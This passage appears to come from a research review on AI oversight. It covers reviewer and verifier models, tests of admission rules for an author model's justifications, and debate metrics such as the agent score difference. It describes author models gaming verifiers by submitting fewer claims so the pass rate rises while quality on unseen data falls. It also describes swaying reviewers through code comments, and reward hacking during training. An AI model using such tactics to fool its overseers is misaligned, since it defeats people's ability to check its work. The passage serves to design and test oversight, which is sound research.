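When the researchers explained the averaging rule to the agent and told it to state fewer claims, it stated 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six tasks. So it could shorten its lists but hadn't discovered that doing so might help. Lee and colleagues say this null result is largely due to their design, since the feedback never mentioned the number of claims and the agent had at most 38 attempts. An author model trained with reinforcement learning gets many more attempts.

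The last failure did appear, at least faintly. When the agent could query the verifier up to four times before submitting, it made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed on four of the six tasks. On the credit task, the share that passed rose from 40% to 50% even though the score on unseen data fell by about half, from 0.034 to 0.016, so the pass rate alone would have been misleading.

Most of these changes were small. Running the same configuration twice changed the number of claims by up to 11% and the score on unseen data by a factor of up to 2.7. Of the changes in the pattern, only the rise to 50% on the credit task and the fall from about 26 claims to 15 on an artificial dataset were larger than this variation. The score on the credit task may have halved partly because the scoring rules cap the score of small designs, and all the winning designs on that task were small when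 the agent could query.

Another result is somewhat doubtful. On a task of sorting product descriptions, adding the score to the reward seemed to lower accuracy on unseen data from 79% to 68%. Lee and colleagues treat this as their most direct evidence that a verifier can backfire. But this task had the lowest pressure, 0.007, and it's hard to see how such a weak term could lower accuracy so much. The drop might be due to the verifier's separate role in breaking ties, or to chance.

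Lee and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. It comes from one model, six tasks and three random seeds (repeated runs from different starting points), and they used their own verifier. Their tests could detect only large trends in the number of claims. On one task, identifying butterflies, the designs were only about 19% accurate. The method may prove more useful than the results, because researchers could calculate a pressure ratio for any reviewer whose output feeds into an author's reward.

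### A test plan for each admission rule

Each of the four admission rules makes a different promise, so each needs a test that could show the promise to be false.

| Admission rule | What to vary | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the justification | Comments and names inside the work, then whether the reviewer sees the justification | Verdicts follow the comments, or showing the justification reduces wrongful refusals without adding wrongful approvals |
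| Read it as an unproven claim | The strength and length of the explanation | A persuasion effect, or an evidence effect that shrinks as explanations get longer |
| Admit only checkable evidence | Whether relevant evidence exists, and whether the author can query the check | Verdicts without relevant evidence, or a rising pass rate while quality on unseen cases falls |
| Admit argument and an opponent | Which side the author argues, with and without an opponent | The opponent doesn't increase what the author gains by arguing for the truth |

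A reviewer that never sees the author's justification can still read comments in the code. To test whether comments sway it, a team can write two versions of an unsound patch that differ only in their comments and confirm that both compile to the same program. If the reviewer approves one version more often, the author can still influence the reviewer through comments. The second part of the test is the comparison proposed earlier for command reviewers, between admission rules that include the agent's prose and rules that exclude it.

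The two-by-two test applies directly to a reviewer that reads the justification as an unproven claim. The test should include a condition with no explanation, and true explanations that point to a decisive fact. If those true explanations don't improve the reviewer's verdicts, the team might as well withhold the justification, which is safer and costs less to run.

A reviewer that accepts only checkable evidence should abstain when that evidence is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this by removing the evidence from their packets. The reviewer must also use the evidence it has. One measure of this, used by Xu, is the share of one-sided verdicts that a reviewer gives after itself listing evidence for the other side. This measure needs no second query, but it depends on the reviewer having sorted the evidence correctly.

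If authors are rewarded for passing the check, the team should calculate the pressure ratio before it takes their good behaviour as reassuring. It should also count claims separately from the pass rate and keep some cases that authors can't query.

In debate, the reviewer's accuracy can be a badly misleading measure of oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge that believes whatever the model under review tells it. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

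They propose the *agent score difference* instead. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the judge gives the author's answer when the author argues for the true one, and $p_F$ the probability when it argues for a false one. The measure is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

If the judge believes a truthful author with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. The difference is zero for a judge that believes everything or doubts every answer equally. If approval rates replace the probabilities, the difference is the logarithm of an approval's likelihood ratio, so a team that has run the two-by-two test already has the numbers to calculate it.

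In a small trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, with 100 grade-school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate had the largest agent score difference. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone. The researchers told the models which side to argue, so their measure relies on the assumption that a model told to mislead behaves like one that misleads without being told to.

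The team should also compare debate with using a better reviewer, which Elasky and colleagues found can provide much of the same benefit.

All of these tests measure how a reviewer performs on the models it has reviewed so far. If the team will also use its verdicts to train a model, they should repeat the tests during training and track how fast the results get worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that the speed of this decline may matter more than the reviewer's initial reliability.
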